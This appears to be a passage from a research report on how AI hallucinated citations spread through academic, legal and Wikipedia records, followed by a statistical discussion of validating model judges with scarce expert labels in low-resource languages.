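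Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, argue that models' scores on legal tests are an upper bound on their performance for people without lawyers, because experts have already tidied the test questions. People without lawyers may bury the important fact in a long story or omit it. In local law, that fact could be as simple as whether a house is inside the city limits. When Lou and Shin made exam questions messier in ways typical of such users, all three models they tested did worse. At least one side has no lawyer in about three-quarters of the 20 million civil cases that reach American state courts each year.

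### Tribal and customary law

Tribal nations in the United States make their own laws, and those that are not online are harder to retrieve. Washington State Bar News' *Navigating Tribal Law Research* (2025) warns lawyers who rely on Westlaw or Lexis that databases don't cover tribal law comprehensively. The National Indian Law Library's *Researching Tribal Codes and Constitutions* lets users search more than 240 tribal codes and 400 constitutions. But each nation decides whether to share its texts there, and according to the library's *Tribal Law Gateway*, that permission doesn't extend to any other database. A developer who wants to add a code to a retrieval system has to ask the nation for permission.

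Some tribal law is customary. The Tribal Law and Policy Institute quotes an opinion in the 2001 Supreme Court case *Nevada v. Hicks* that describes tribal law as "still frequently unwritten". However, Fletcher (2025) writes in *AI and Tribal Court Practice* that most of the work involves constitutions, statutes and court precedents, which are not especially costly to research, though customary law can be much harder to find and apply.

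Many tribal courts are also young, so even a routine case may raise a question that no judge there has decided, which leaves a model no ruling to retrieve. Fletcher examined AI-written research memos and court documents on one common issue, tribal immunity from lawsuits, and saw both great potential and definite pitfalls in such tools.

A model could also answer from the wrong body of law. Francisco (2026), in *Tribal & Indigenous Legal Research*, distinguishes a tribal nation's own law from federal Indian law, which governs the nation's relationship with the United States. Francisco adds that a nation may have laws that don't appear online because it chose not to publish them. A system that finds no relevant law should report that and refer the user to the tribe's offices, instead of concluding that no rule exists.

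## How invented sources gain standing through citation

A model that can't find a rule or a report about a plant may invent one, and a source for it. Anyone who looks up the source can usually discover the mistake within minutes. If nobody checks, other people may cite the source too, and each citation makes it look better established. This is citation laundering, in which an invented source or unsupported claim gains credibility because people cite it.

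### A paper that does not exist

Google Scholar lists a 2024 paper called "Distraction-based attack prompts", by Wei Chen, Arjun Kumar and Lin Yang. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, looked for it at the conference where it had supposedly appeared. They found no such paper by these authors and nothing with a similar title, but at least two papers cite it.

An invented reference could gain standing in a few steps. A model makes up a plausible title while helping someone draft a paper, and the author leaves it in the reference list. Google Scholar, which builds some of its entries from papers' reference lists, adds one for the invented title. Another author finds the entry and cites it without looking for the paper. Later, a new model learns the title from both papers, or a program that checks references finds the entry and accepts it as proof that the paper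 exists.

An author who copies an invented citation from another paper may never have used AI, so Sakai and colleagues argue against automatically punishing people for such citations. Ordinary mistakes spread in the same way. The researchers found that one faulty database entry for a real paper had passed into hundreds of later citations.

Repeated citation could also make an invented source harder to detect in a model's answers. Asking a model the same question several times can expose a guess if the answers differ, but a model that has seen an invented title in 20 reference lists might give it every time. This is an inference from the earlier research on rare facts, and nobody seems to have tested it on invented references.

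### Real sources can mislead too

An invented source is the easiest fault to find. In the Colombian law test, models cited nonexistent sources far less often than real sources that didn't support the claim. A third fault is circular sourcing. Suppose someone adds an unsourced sentence to Wikipedia about how Secoya speakers use a pepper shrub. A journalist repeats it, and a Wikipedia editor then cites the journalist's article to support the original sentence. The article is real and agrees with the sentence, but it contains no new evidence.

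| Fault | Does the source exist? | Does it support the claim? | How to find the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented source | No | It can't | Look for the source |
| Unsupported claim | Yes | No | Read the source |
| Circular sourcing | Yes | Yes, but without independent evidence | Find out where its author got the claim |

Circular sourcing can produce reference lists that look as convincing as those built on independent reports, even though the evidence is weaker. Suppose a botanist thinks a reported plant use is as likely to be real as not, and that a genuine report is three times as likely if the use is real as if it isn't. Three independent genuine reports would raise the odds that the use is real to 27 to 1. If three articles all rely on the same genuine report, the odds are only 3 to 1, and if they all rely on an invented one, the odds are still even.

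### An estimate from 111 million references

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimated how many invented references reach the academic literature. They extracted 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Most of the papers were preprints, which authors post before peer review, and the rest came from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

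A program searched two large indexes for each title and matched 95.1% of the references. A language model helped remove entries that weren't academic works and repair titles the program had misread, which left 1.54% unmatched. The researchers then searched Google Scholar for the remaining titles.

A reference that still has no match may be real but have a typing error in its title, or come from a journal the indexes don't cover. The share of unmatched references was fairly stable until late 2022, so the researchers used it as a baseline for ordinary errors and counted only the later excess as invented. If 100 in every 10,000 references had no match before 2023 and 130 have none now, the method would estimate that 30 in every 10,000 are invented, without identifying which ones.

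By August 2025, the excess had reached 0.21% of references in the biology preprint collection bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 0.39% in arXiv, which mainly covers physics, mathematics and computing. It was 1.91% in SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities. If the trends continued to December, the four collections gained an estimated 146,932 invented citations in 2025. Nearly two-thirds of the August total came from PubMed Central, where the researchers examined a 10% sample.

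The estimate assumes that ordinary errors stayed at their old rate. If authors started citing more obscure but real works after 2022, the method would count some of those as invented. But papers with more signs of AI-assisted writing also had more unmatched references, so AI is the likelier explanation for most of the rise. Many papers contained a few such references each, so rejecting the worst papers would leave most of these references in place.

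Peer review didn't remove most invented citations either. Zhao and colleagues took 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that contained unmatched references, checked their published versions in PubMed Central, and found that 85.3% of the invented citations were still there. This figure covers only biology papers that journals accepted. On arXiv, an estimated 78.8% of invented citations passed moderation, but moderators there don't systematically check references.

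The researchers also found that some references match no real publication but already appear in Google Scholar because other papers cite them. The rate of such references has risen steeply since 2024 in all four collections.

The researchers accepted a reference as real if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited the same title. That rule makes sense for old books and obscure reports, which may appear there only as citations. But it also treats an invented paper as real once enough papers have cited it, so the estimate of 146,932 misses the invented sources that have gained the most standing through citation.

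### What people find when they check

In three smaller audits, a program flagged suspicious references and people then checked them. Sakai and colleagues covered six language technology conferences. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) covered eight publication venues in AI and computer security. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, for a February 2027 conference) covered computing education research.

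| Audit | Papers covered | Flagged by the program | Confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakai and colleagues | 17,842 from 2024–2025 | 2,950 papers | 295 papers (10%) |
| Xu and colleagues | 56,381 from 2020–2025 | 2,530 references | 739 references (29%) |
| Denny and colleagues | 5,225 from 2021–2026 | 464 references | 30 references (6%) |

All three audits found an increase. The number of language technology papers with at least one invented reference rose from 20 in 2024 to 275 in 2025. In AI and security, the share of papers with an invalid reference rose from an average of 0.89% in 2020–2024 to 1.61% in 2025. At the largest computing education conference in the third audit, the number of invented references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. The AI and security figures show that untraceable references were a problem before most researchers had access to a chatbot, though on a smaller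 scale.

Most of the suspicious references were legitimate. Denny and colleagues examined 828 references whose authors seemed not to match the publisher's records. In 229 cases, the published paper was correct and the publisher's database had garbled the reference. Another 188 were acceptable variations, and 150 were committee reports, which people cite in many different ways. Special characters caused some of the mismatches. For example, the database had turned the surname Chesñevar into "Ches nevar". Many minority languages use letters that English lacks, so references to their authors may be more likely to be flagged by mistake.

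Of the 30 references that Denny and colleagues confirmed as invented, 13 had no real counterpart. The other 17 combined the title of a real paper with at least some false authors. A program that compares only titles, like the one Zhao and colleagues used, would accept all 17. Zhao and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that real titles with false details are relatively uncommon. The computing education audit doesn't show how common they are, because its search targeted real titles with the wrong authors.

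Checking references by hand is slow. A team of 16 people took about a month to review the 2,530 references in the AI and security audit. When Xu and colleagues surveyed 94 researchers, 41.5% of authors admitted copying ready-made reference entries without checking them, and 76.7% of reviewers said they don't check references thoroughly.

### What a citation checker can do

Several free programs can do the first part of this work. Abbonato (2026), in *CheckIfExist*, describes one that looks up a reference in Crossref, an index of more than 140 million works. If it finds no good match or the details disagree, it also tries two other indexes, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. It compares titles with a formula that allows for small differences:

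similarity = 1 − (single-letter changes needed) / (length of the longer title)

A 60-letter title with three wrong letters would score 0.95. Xu and colleagues treat any score at or below 0.9 as suspicious. In their data, 0.4% of references from real papers scored that low, compared with 50.3% of references that language models generated. CheckIfExist also compares author names. A reference with a perfect title but none of the right authors scores 50 out of 100 before other adjustments, so the program can catch some references that a title search would miss.

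These programs work well only if the indexes cover the literature. Abbonato notes that Crossref may lack regional journals and older works. Suppose a checker examines 1,000 references, of which 50 are invented, and flags every one that its index doesn't list:

| Share of real works in the index | Real references flagged | Invented references flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
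| 98% | 19 | 50 | 72% |
| 90% | 95 | 50 | 34% |
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% |

With good coverage, most flags point to a real problem, but at 50% coverage nine in ten are false alarms, and an editor might reasonably start to ignore them. The example also assumes that the index contains none of the invented works, since any it did contain would not be flagged.

Finding a source is also easier than judging whether it supports a claim. Zhao and colleagues consider misuse of real sources more common than invented ones, and they know of no reliable way to detect it. The University of Edinburgh's *Wikipedia at 24* describes an early attempt called SIDE, a 2023 program that learned from the references in more than 8,000 of Wikipedia's best articles to help editors with references in the rest. A small language edition may have very few articles good enough to learn from.

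### How Westlaw and Lexis contained an invented case

In June 2023, Judge Castel of the federal court in Manhattan issued an order in *Mata v. Avianca* about a lawyer who had cited cases invented by AI. The judge attached a copy of one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, with a watermarked warning not to cite it.

The databases made the problem worse at first. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), both loaded the full text of the invented opinion and added links to the cases it cited, which led to more invented cases. Within a few days, they had replaced the text with an image that had no links and added disclaimers.

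By June 2026, Lexis had recorded 289 citations of *Mata* by other courts. Only one other court had cited *Varghese*, in a decision that disciplined a lawyer and used the case as a warning about invented cases. This is the clearest example of successful repair, but it is unusual because *Varghese* is probably the best-known invented case in the world, so a judge would be likely to recognise it. The count also leaves out the documents that lawyers file.

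Lexis and Westlaw now put a notice on decisions that discuss suspect citations and try to avoid linking those citations. Even so, both databases have occasionally linked an invented case to a real one with the same citation number. In early June 2026, Lexis had 889 decisions with such a notice and Westlaw had 797. UNC Law Library points out that these totals include only the cases where someone noticed the problem and a court reported it.

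### An opinion that others had already cited

False citations are more dangerous in a judge's opinion than in a lawyer's brief, because other courts may treat the opinion as authority. On 30 June 2025, Judge Julien Neals of the federal court in New Jersey issued an opinion allowing a shareholder suit against the drug company CorMedix to continue. Shareholders' lawyers in a similar suit against Outlook Therapeutics then cited the opinion in support, according to Techdirt's *Judge Pulls Opinion Full Of AI-Style Hallucinations*.

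On 22 July, a lawyer for CorMedix wrote to Judge Neals about errors in his opinion. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, published part of the letter. The opinion had described three requests to dismiss a suit as denied when the courts had granted them, and it had attributed many quotations to decisions that didn't contain them. ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes* names one of the three cases, *Dang v. Amarin Corp.* *Dang* is a real decision from Judge Neals's court, so a program that only checked whether it exists would have found nothing wrong.

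Neals (2025) later explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission, and that the court had released an early draft by mistake, before the usual citation check. The judge removed the opinion so that nobody would rely on it. Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings* reports that a corrected version in late August reached the same result, so the judge's conclusion apparently didn't depend on the false citations. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* describes a similar admission by a judge in Mississippi.

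The opinion was public for about three weeks. Outlook's lawyers also warned the second court, which was hearing their case, about the errors. Lawyers on the losing side have a strong reason to read every case an opinion cites, and their clients pay them to do it. Reviewers of scientific papers rarely have either incentive.

### Machine-written news on French Wikipedia

Wikipedia has no paid editors to vet its sources, and its volunteers rely on independent publications to support what they write. Machine-written news sites make sources harder to vet because they can look like ordinary newspapers. The French news outlet Next keeps a list of French-language sites that its staff judge to be mostly machine-written. According to Truong's *IA et faux médias* (2026), the list grew from 1,000 sites in January 2025 to nearly 20,000 by November 2026.

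That month, Next reported that French Wikipedia contained more than 30,000 references to 2,187 of these sites, as summarised in LaLIST's *Sites d’infos générés par IA* (2026). Many claims therefore rest on pages that probably nobody checked before publication, although some may still be true, because a machine-written article can repeat accurate news. Next classifies the sites by eye, which could lead to mistakes, but Wikipedia's volunteers found no false positives when they reviewed an earlier list of about 800.

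Some of these references may be circular. A model that learned a claim from Wikipedia could repeat it on a news site, which a Wikipedia editor could then cite to support the same claim. The published figures don't show how often this happens.

In December 2026, volunteers are removing references to one site a day for 31 days. Removing references to all 2,187 sites would take six years at that pace, though starting with the most cited ones would help. Wikimedia France, an association that supports Wikipedia, and Next also plan to block future references of this kind. Even with many volunteers and a list made by professional journalists, repair is slower here than it was at Westlaw and Lexis, where a few editors could change an entry for every user at once.

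Correcting the record worked best where a central index had paid editors. An index alone isn't enough, since Google Scholar has one and still lists papers that don't exist.

### Sources that no index lists

None of these audits measured invented citations about folk knowledge or in small languages, so their implications for those fields can only be inferred. The closest evidence comes from the EMNLP conference in 2025, where Sakai and colleagues found that research on low-resource languages was among the areas with relatively high numbers and proportions of affected papers. This may be because few reviewers know the literature well enough to notice a false title.

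An invented source probably needs fewer citations to gain standing where records are scarce. One invented paper about English grammar would be outnumbered by thousands of real ones. But if only one genuine report describes how the Secoya use a plant, a single invented report could make a different use seem equally well supported. If two later reviews cite the invented report, it could look better established than the real one.

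Checking citations is also less informative here. The Cámara-Leret compilation draws on works that go back to 1504, and many such publications may not appear in Crossref. A reader who finds no entry for an old mission report can't tell whether a model invented it or nobody indexed it. An editor might therefore delete a real source, or keep an invented one because its obscurity seems to explain the missing entry.

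In the study by Zhao and colleagues, real researchers named in invented references had published 68.8% more papers than those named in comparable real references. If the same pattern holds for folk knowledge, models would tend to attribute invented reports to well-known outside scholars. A reader might then trust the report because of the name, and the community would get no credit even for practices the model described correctly.

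Spoken testimony has no title to look up. An editor who accepts only indexed publications would keep out many invented sources, but would also exclude the people who know most about a practice. If the speaker agrees to share it, a dated recording would give later readers something to check.

Local law is easier to verify because a city can confirm whether an ordinance exists. But Westlaw and Lexis created their notices for court decisions, and the United States has no central list of local codes. If a model invented a San Francisco ordinance on deposits and several tenant websites repeated it, someone would have to correct each site separately.

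Small collections have the advantage that a small team could check every source, which it could not do for the whole English-language literature. In one month, 16 people checked 2,530 references. At that pace, they could check the 700 works behind the compilation of Amazonian plant uses in about eight days. Old and scattered works would take longer to find, and someone would have to pay for the time, but a project could then publish a list of sources that a person has seen.

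## Grading by models when expert hours are few

A developer comparing models may have 10,000 answers to grade and only one linguist with a few free days, so many developers use a model judge. How well this works depends on the language, what the judge has to grade, and whether anyone has compared its grades with a competent person's.

### How often anyone checks the judge

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* reviewed papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language technology research. Of 650 papers that mentioned model judges, only 33 used them to grade text in multilingual settings or low-resource languages. Of those, 23 compared the judge with human labels or other established labels in at least one language, two checked only the judge's consistency, and eight did neither.

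Some researchers check a model judge against human ratings in only one language, and that language is sometimes English, where a check is least necessary. One team built a judge for conversations in five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English. Another treated a judge's preferences as correct in 18 languages, including Telugu and Yorùbá, without consulting any speakers. None of the 33 papers covered a Pacific Island or Indigenous American language, so the review contains no evidence about Fijian or Secoya. The judges were also much alike, with GPT models used in 26 papers and no other judges used in ten of those.

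Where researchers did check, the results varied widely. Model judges grading science exams in English and German had a correlation of 0.95 with expert graders. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, GPT-4's agreement with people in ten Indian languages was 0.49 when it chose the better of two answers and 0.31 when it scored answers one at a time. A model judge of Swiss legal summaries had a correlation of 0.26 with lawyers' ratings. It did slightly better on whether a summary cited the right articles, and much worse (0.07) on clarity and coherence. These judges are from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones may do better, but a developer would need to check.

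### What a judge can and can't recognise

Model judges do best when the right verdict is clear from the text alone. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), models judged whether a reply complied with a request for misinformation or refused it. They typically matched human verdicts more than 85% of the time, though notably less often in Igbo.

Knowledge is harder for models to grade than compliance. Uzor and colleagues compared Gemini 2.0 Flash's grades with those of their Igbo linguist on 1,238 explanations of Igbo culture written by other models. Agreement was 0.83 on language quality but only 0.11 on factual accuracy. The linguist's accuracy scores averaged 0.05 out of 2, while Gemini's averaged 0.57. Most of Gemini's own explanations had also fallen short, so it often lacked the knowledge to recognise a wrong one.

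A third of the answers behind the strong result for language came from prompts entirely in English, and many of the others had broken down into repetition or nonsense, which is easy to spot. The result therefore doesn't show that a judge would detect *kana* where Fijian needs *kania*. The Bashkir judges had a subtler task, and their scores tracked those of native speakers moderately on grammar and coherence but not on correctness of language.

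Model judges can also be too harsh. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026) compared GPT-5.2 with native speakers as graders of language lessons in ten African languages, and the speakers usually gave higher scores, especially for teaching quality and linguistic accuracy. A developer therefore can't correct for leniency by subtracting a fixed amount from every judge's scores.

Burkert and colleagues found a way to grade Fijian translation without asking a judge to read Fijian. A model translates an English sentence into Fijian and then, in a separate request, back into English. Three judges compare the two English versions. On 300 of these round trips in various languages, the judges' average score correlated at 0.78 with the average of three professional annotators. The method is useful for checking whether the meaning survived, but it is a weak test of the Fijian because a model that mistakenly writes *kana*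 could still translate it back into perfect English.

### Consistent judges can be consistently wrong

A developer without expert labels may settle for checking that a model judge is consistent. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) gave five judges the same correct answers in different languages, covering a total of 25. A fair judge would give an answer the same verdict in every language. The paper reports average agreement across languages of about 0.3, with the worst results in low-resource languages, but its detailed results average lower, at about 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades. Larger models and models with more multilingual training were not reliably more consistent.

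These figures make the judges look less consistent than they were. On a reading test in 11 languages, GPT-3.5 accepted 98% of the correct answers, and its verdicts in any two languages matched about 96% of the time. Its agreement score was still only 0.14, because the score discounts matches expected by chance, and chance alone would produce almost as many when nearly every verdict is "correct". A more serious limitation is that Fu and Liu used only correct answers, so their test could not detect a judge that also accepts wrong ones, which was the main fault of the Igbo judge.

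Making a judge more consistent does not reliably make it more accurate. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) had a judge assess several language versions of the same item and combined the verdicts by vote. Accuracy rose by about one percentage point on four of six tests, but fell from 59% to 49% and from 67% to 50% on the other two. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) had a judge mark and categorise passages in AI-generated stories for African communities. In Hausa, repeated runs agreed on the category 91% of the time, but the passages the judge marked scored only 0.08 out of 1 for agreement with the human annotations, or 0.20 with credit for partial overlap. The human annotators also agreed with each other less than the judge's repeated runs did, so the mismatch is not entirely due to the judge.

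How well a judge appears to agree with humans also depends on which humans are chosen. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used 1,600 English news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had rated separately. The same judge had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowdworkers. The crowdworkers weren't answering at random, since each one's ratings predicted the others' fairly well, but they were responding to something else that varied with the news article rather than with the system that had summarised it. This is a single dataset, and it doesn't show which group was right, but a developer who hires whoever is available could validate a judge against the wrong standard.

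### Correcting many grades with a few labels

A biased judge can still be useful if a developer measures the bias. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this with a small number of expert labels. The judge grades every answer, an expert grades a random sample, and the developer uses the differences between them to correct the judge's average. With 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the estimate is:

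corrected pass rate = judge's pass rate on all answers + average of (expert's verdict − judge's verdict) on the sample

If N is the total number of answers and n is the number the expert labels, the standard error, a measure of how far the estimate typically falls from the true value, is approximately:

√(variance of the judge's verdicts / N + variance of the differences / n)

In an invented example, a model judge passes 82% of 10,000 Fijian answers, and a linguist grades 100 of them. Of those 100, the judge passed 80 and the linguist passes 69, because the judge wrongly passed 13 and wrongly failed 2. The judge's pass rate on the sample is therefore 11 percentage points too high, and subtracting this from 82% gives a corrected pass rate of 71%.

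The differences are −1 for 13 answers, +1 for 2 and 0 for the other 85, so their variance is 0.15 − 0.11² = 0.138. The judge's verdicts have a variance of 0.82 × 0.18 = 0.148. The standard error is therefore √(0.148/10,000 + 0.138/100) = 0.037. With the linguist's labels alone, it would be √(0.69 × 0.31/100) = 0.046.

| Method | Estimated pass rate | Standard error | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
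| Judge alone | 82% | 0.4 points | 81–83% |
| Linguist's 100 labels alone | 69% | 4.6 points | 60–78% |
| Both together | 71% | 3.7 points | 64–78% |

Using the judge's grades alone gives the narrowest range and the least accurate estimate. The standard error covers only chance variation between answers, not the judge's mistakes, so grading a million more answers would narrow the range without correcting the estimate. The linguist would have to label about 153 answers instead of 100 to get a standard error of 0.037 without the judge.

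A refinement applies only part of the correction, depending on how closely the judge's grades follow the expert's. Here the best share is about 73%, which moves the estimate to 70.5% and makes the 100 expert labels as informative as about 167 would be without the judge. If the judge's grades turn out to be useless, the share falls to zero, and the developer still has the expert's labels and has lost only the cost of running the judge.

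*Noisy but Valid* (2026) and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) start from the judge's two error rates instead. In the example, the judge passed 67 of the 69 right answers (97%) and 13 of the 31 wrong ones (42%). If a share x of all answers is right, the judge should pass 0.97x + 0.42(1 − x) of them. Setting this equal to 0.82 gives x = 0.73, close to the first estimate. Reusing the two rates for the next model without further labels works only if the judge makes the same kinds of errors on that model's answers.

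Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) explain in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* that the correction requires labelled answers that are representative of the rest and new to the judge. If the linguist skips sentences in an unfamiliar dialect, and those are the ones the model gets wrong, the result will be too high, and so would an estimate from the linguist's labels alone. If a developer adjusts the judge's instructions until they fit the 100 labels and then uses those labels to measure the judge's bias, the correction will be too small and the range too narrow.

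The method also relies on the expert's verdict being correct. If the linguist and the judge make the same mistake about a verb, their grades won't differ and the correction will leave the mistake in place.

### Why the savings are limited

The closer the judge's verdicts track the expert's, the more labels the developer saves. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that with random sampling and pass-or-fail grades, no unbiased method can make each expert label worth more than this many ordinary ones:

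1 / (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the expert's. In the Fijian example, ρ² is about 0.41, so the 100 labels could never be worth more than 169 labels, however many answers the judge grades.

When the judge is no better than the model it grades, meaning that it agrees with the experts no more often than the model is right, ρ² is at most 0.5. The judge can then at best halve the number of expert labels needed.

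If a model gets 90 of 100 answers right and a judge misgrades 10, then in the best case the judge fails all 10 wrong answers and 10 right ones. Half of its failing grades are false alarms, ρ² is 0.44, and 100 expert labels are worth as much as 180 without the judge. In the worst case, the judge passes everything. It still agrees with the experts 90% of the time, but it gives no information about which answers are wrong.

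The limit is higher for a better judge. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it grades, it can reduce the amount of expert grading needed by at most a factor of four. But in experiments with well-known English tests, Dorner and colleagues rarely saw reductions above a factor of two, even when the judge was somewhat stronger than the model, and reductions were often much smaller on multiple-choice questions. Reductions above a factor of two occurred mainly when a leading model judged a much weaker one. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a pass or fail helped a little.

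The limit doesn't apply when grading is much easier than answering, for example when the judge can look up a deposit rate that the model had to recall from memory.

Without expert labels, a weak judge can reverse the ranking of models that are better than it is. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, model A gets those 80 and 5 more, and model B gets those 80 and 15 more. A differs from the judge on 5 questions and B on 15, so the judge scores A at 95% and B at 85%, when their true scores are 85% and 95%. Dorner and colleagues proved that this reversal always happens with yes-or-no questions when every model gets right everything the judge does and more. Real models don't overlap so neatly, but Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate, still badly scrambled the order of the top ten models when it graded them on a general knowledge test.

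### Which answers the experts should see

A random sample is the simplest choice and makes the correction valid on average, but it can miss rare cases. If 2% of the answers use a particular verb form, a random sample of 100 has a 13% chance of including none of them.

A stratified sample avoids this. The developer divides the answers into groups, has an expert label some from each, corrects each group separately and combines the results in proportion to the groups' sizes. In an invented collection, 90% of answers use common verbs and 10% use rare ones. The differences between the judge's and the linguist's grades have a standard deviation of 0.3 for common verbs and 0.6 for rare ones. The table shows three ways to divide 100 expert labels between the two groups.

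| Labels for common verbs | Labels for rare verbs | Standard error overall | Standard error for rare verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 3.4 points | 19 points |
| 82 | 18 | 3.3 points | 14 points |
| 50 | 50 | 3.9 points | 8 points |

The second row gives the most precise overall figure because it allocates labels in proportion to each group's size multiplied by its standard deviation. But a language project probably cares more about the last column. Assigning half of the labels to rare verbs makes the overall figure only slightly less precise and cuts the error for rare verbs by more than half. Even with stratification, the limit on savings still applies within each group.

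Many developers would send experts only the answers on which two judges disagree. This works well for finding mistakes but not for measuring how common they are. Say two judges disagree on 15% of answers, and the first judge's score is 28 points too high on those and 8 points too high on the rest, or 11 points overall. Experts who see only the disputed answers will find the 28-point bias but miss the smaller bias on the rest. Applying the 28-point correction to every answer would lower the first judge's overall score from 82% to 54%, and applying it only to the disputed answers would lower it to 78%, when the correct figure is 71%.

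The remedy is to give every answer a known, nonzero chance of selection and to weight each label by the inverse of that chance. The linguist might label 50 of the 1,500 disputed answers and 50 of the 8,500 others. Each label in the first group then represents 30 answers, and each in the second represents 170. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) develops this idea for items where the model is uncertain. Weighting can't correct for a group that gets no labels. If the linguist labeled only disputed answers, the sample would leave out those on which both judges make the same mistake, because such mistakes don't show up as disagreement.

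Developers also have to decide how many experts should label each answer. If they only need an overall average, labeling 100 answers once usually gives them more information than labeling 50 answers twice. It is still worth having a second expert label perhaps 20 of the 100, to see how often the experts disagree.

### When no label is certain

Sometimes nobody's label is reliable enough to serve as the truth. Alexander Philip Dawid and Allan Skene addressed this problem in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979), using a case in which several anaesthetists had assessed the same patients and the correct assessments were unknown. Their method estimates the correct answers and each rater's error rates together.

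The method starts with a provisional answer for each item, such as the majority vote. It then estimates how often each rater would have been wrong if those answers were correct, and recalculates the answers with more weight on raters with lower estimated error rates. The new answers change the estimated error rates, so the two steps repeat until both barely change.

A simple case shows how this is possible without any known answers. Three raters give yes-or-no verdicts, each rater is equally accurate on both kinds of item, and their mistakes are independent. If two of them are right with probabilities p and q, their rate of agreement follows this rule:

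2 × agreement − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

Suppose raters A and B agree 74% of the time, A and C 66%, and B and C 62%. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives 0.64, the square of A's term, which is twice A's accuracy minus 1. A's term is therefore 0.8, so A is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for B and 70% for C.

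The developer can now weigh their verdicts. The odds that a verdict is right are 9 to 1 for A, 4 to 1 for B and 7 to 3 for C. If A rejects a sentence that B and C accept, A's verdict counts 9 to 1 against the sentence, and the other two together count 9.3 to 1 in its favour. A simple majority vote would accept the sentence without showing that the evidence was almost tied.

*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) applies this weighting to model judges and points out that a judge that is right 30% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, because the developer can reverse its verdicts. But the developer has to know that the judge is usually wrong, and agreement alone can't show this. Three raters who are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time agree exactly as often as three who are right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. The Dawid-Skene method therefore has to assume that the raters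 are mostly right, which may be false for the verbs that models and casual readers get wrong.

### Rewarding honest answers

Raters may also keep a correct opinion to themselves. If a project pays them for matching the majority, a Fijian speaker who knows that *kana* is wrong but expects most others to accept it will earn more by accepting it too.

Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced the peer-prediction method in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005). Each rater's report is used to update a forecast of what another rater will say, and the first rater is paid according to how accurate that forecast is. In an invented example, raters reject 10% of sentences overall, but the chance that the next rater rejects a sentence is 40% if the first rejected it and about 7% if the first accepted it. A speaker who thinks a sentence is wrong should therefore expect the next rater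 to reject it with 40% probability. Reporting that opinion honestly produces the 40% forecast, which has an expected score of −0.67 on the usual logarithmic scale. Hiding it produces the 7% forecast, with an expected score of −1.12. The speaker can therefore expect a higher payment for an honest report, even though the next rater will probably accept the sentence.

This requires the project to know those probabilities in advance. Dražen Prelec removed that requirement in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004) by asking each person two questions: what is your answer, and what share of people will give each answer? The main part of the score rewards answers that are more common than people predicted:

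score = log(share who gave the answer / average predicted share)

Suppose 60 of 100 Fijian speakers accept the *kana* sentence and 40 reject it, but on average they predicted that 80% would accept and 20% would reject. Those who rejected it score log(0.40/0.20) = 0.69, and those who accepted it score log(0.60/0.80) = −0.29. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions.

Honesty is the best strategy because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Someone who rejects the sentence will expect rejection to be more common than the average person predicts, and will therefore expect to score well by answering honestly. The proof assumes many respondents who start with the same general beliefs and expect everyone else to answer honestly.

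The scores reward honest answers, which can still be wrong. But in 2017, Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy showed that answers that are more common than people predicted can be better than majority ones. Many people think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Those who know it isn't expect others to get it wrong, so the correct answer is more popular than predicted. Knowledgeable raters of Fijian might likewise predict that most people will miss an error.

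For folk knowledge, these methods are better suited to testing whether people hold a belief than whether a remedy works. They also need more raters than many projects have. With five raters, one changed answer moves the actual share by 20 percentage points, so the difference between the actual and predicted shares may mean very little.

### When the raters share a mistake

All of these methods treat agreement, or more agreement than expected, as evidence of knowledge, but raters who make the same mistakes also agree. Suppose two model judges learned from the same web pages. Each grades 70% of Fijian sentences correctly, and because their mistakes overlap, they agree 95% of the time. A linguist who grades 95% of the sentences correctly, and whose mistakes are independent of theirs, agrees with each model 68% of the time.

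| Rater | True accuracy | Accuracy estimated from agreement |
|---|---|---|
| First model judge | 70% | 97% |
| Second model judge | 70% | 97% |
| Linguist | 95% | 69% |

The three-rater formula almost exactly reverses the raters' standing. A developer who used these estimates would overrule the linguist whenever the two models agreed, including in the 27.5% of cases where both are wrong. Adding a third model with the same training would make the result look even more certain.

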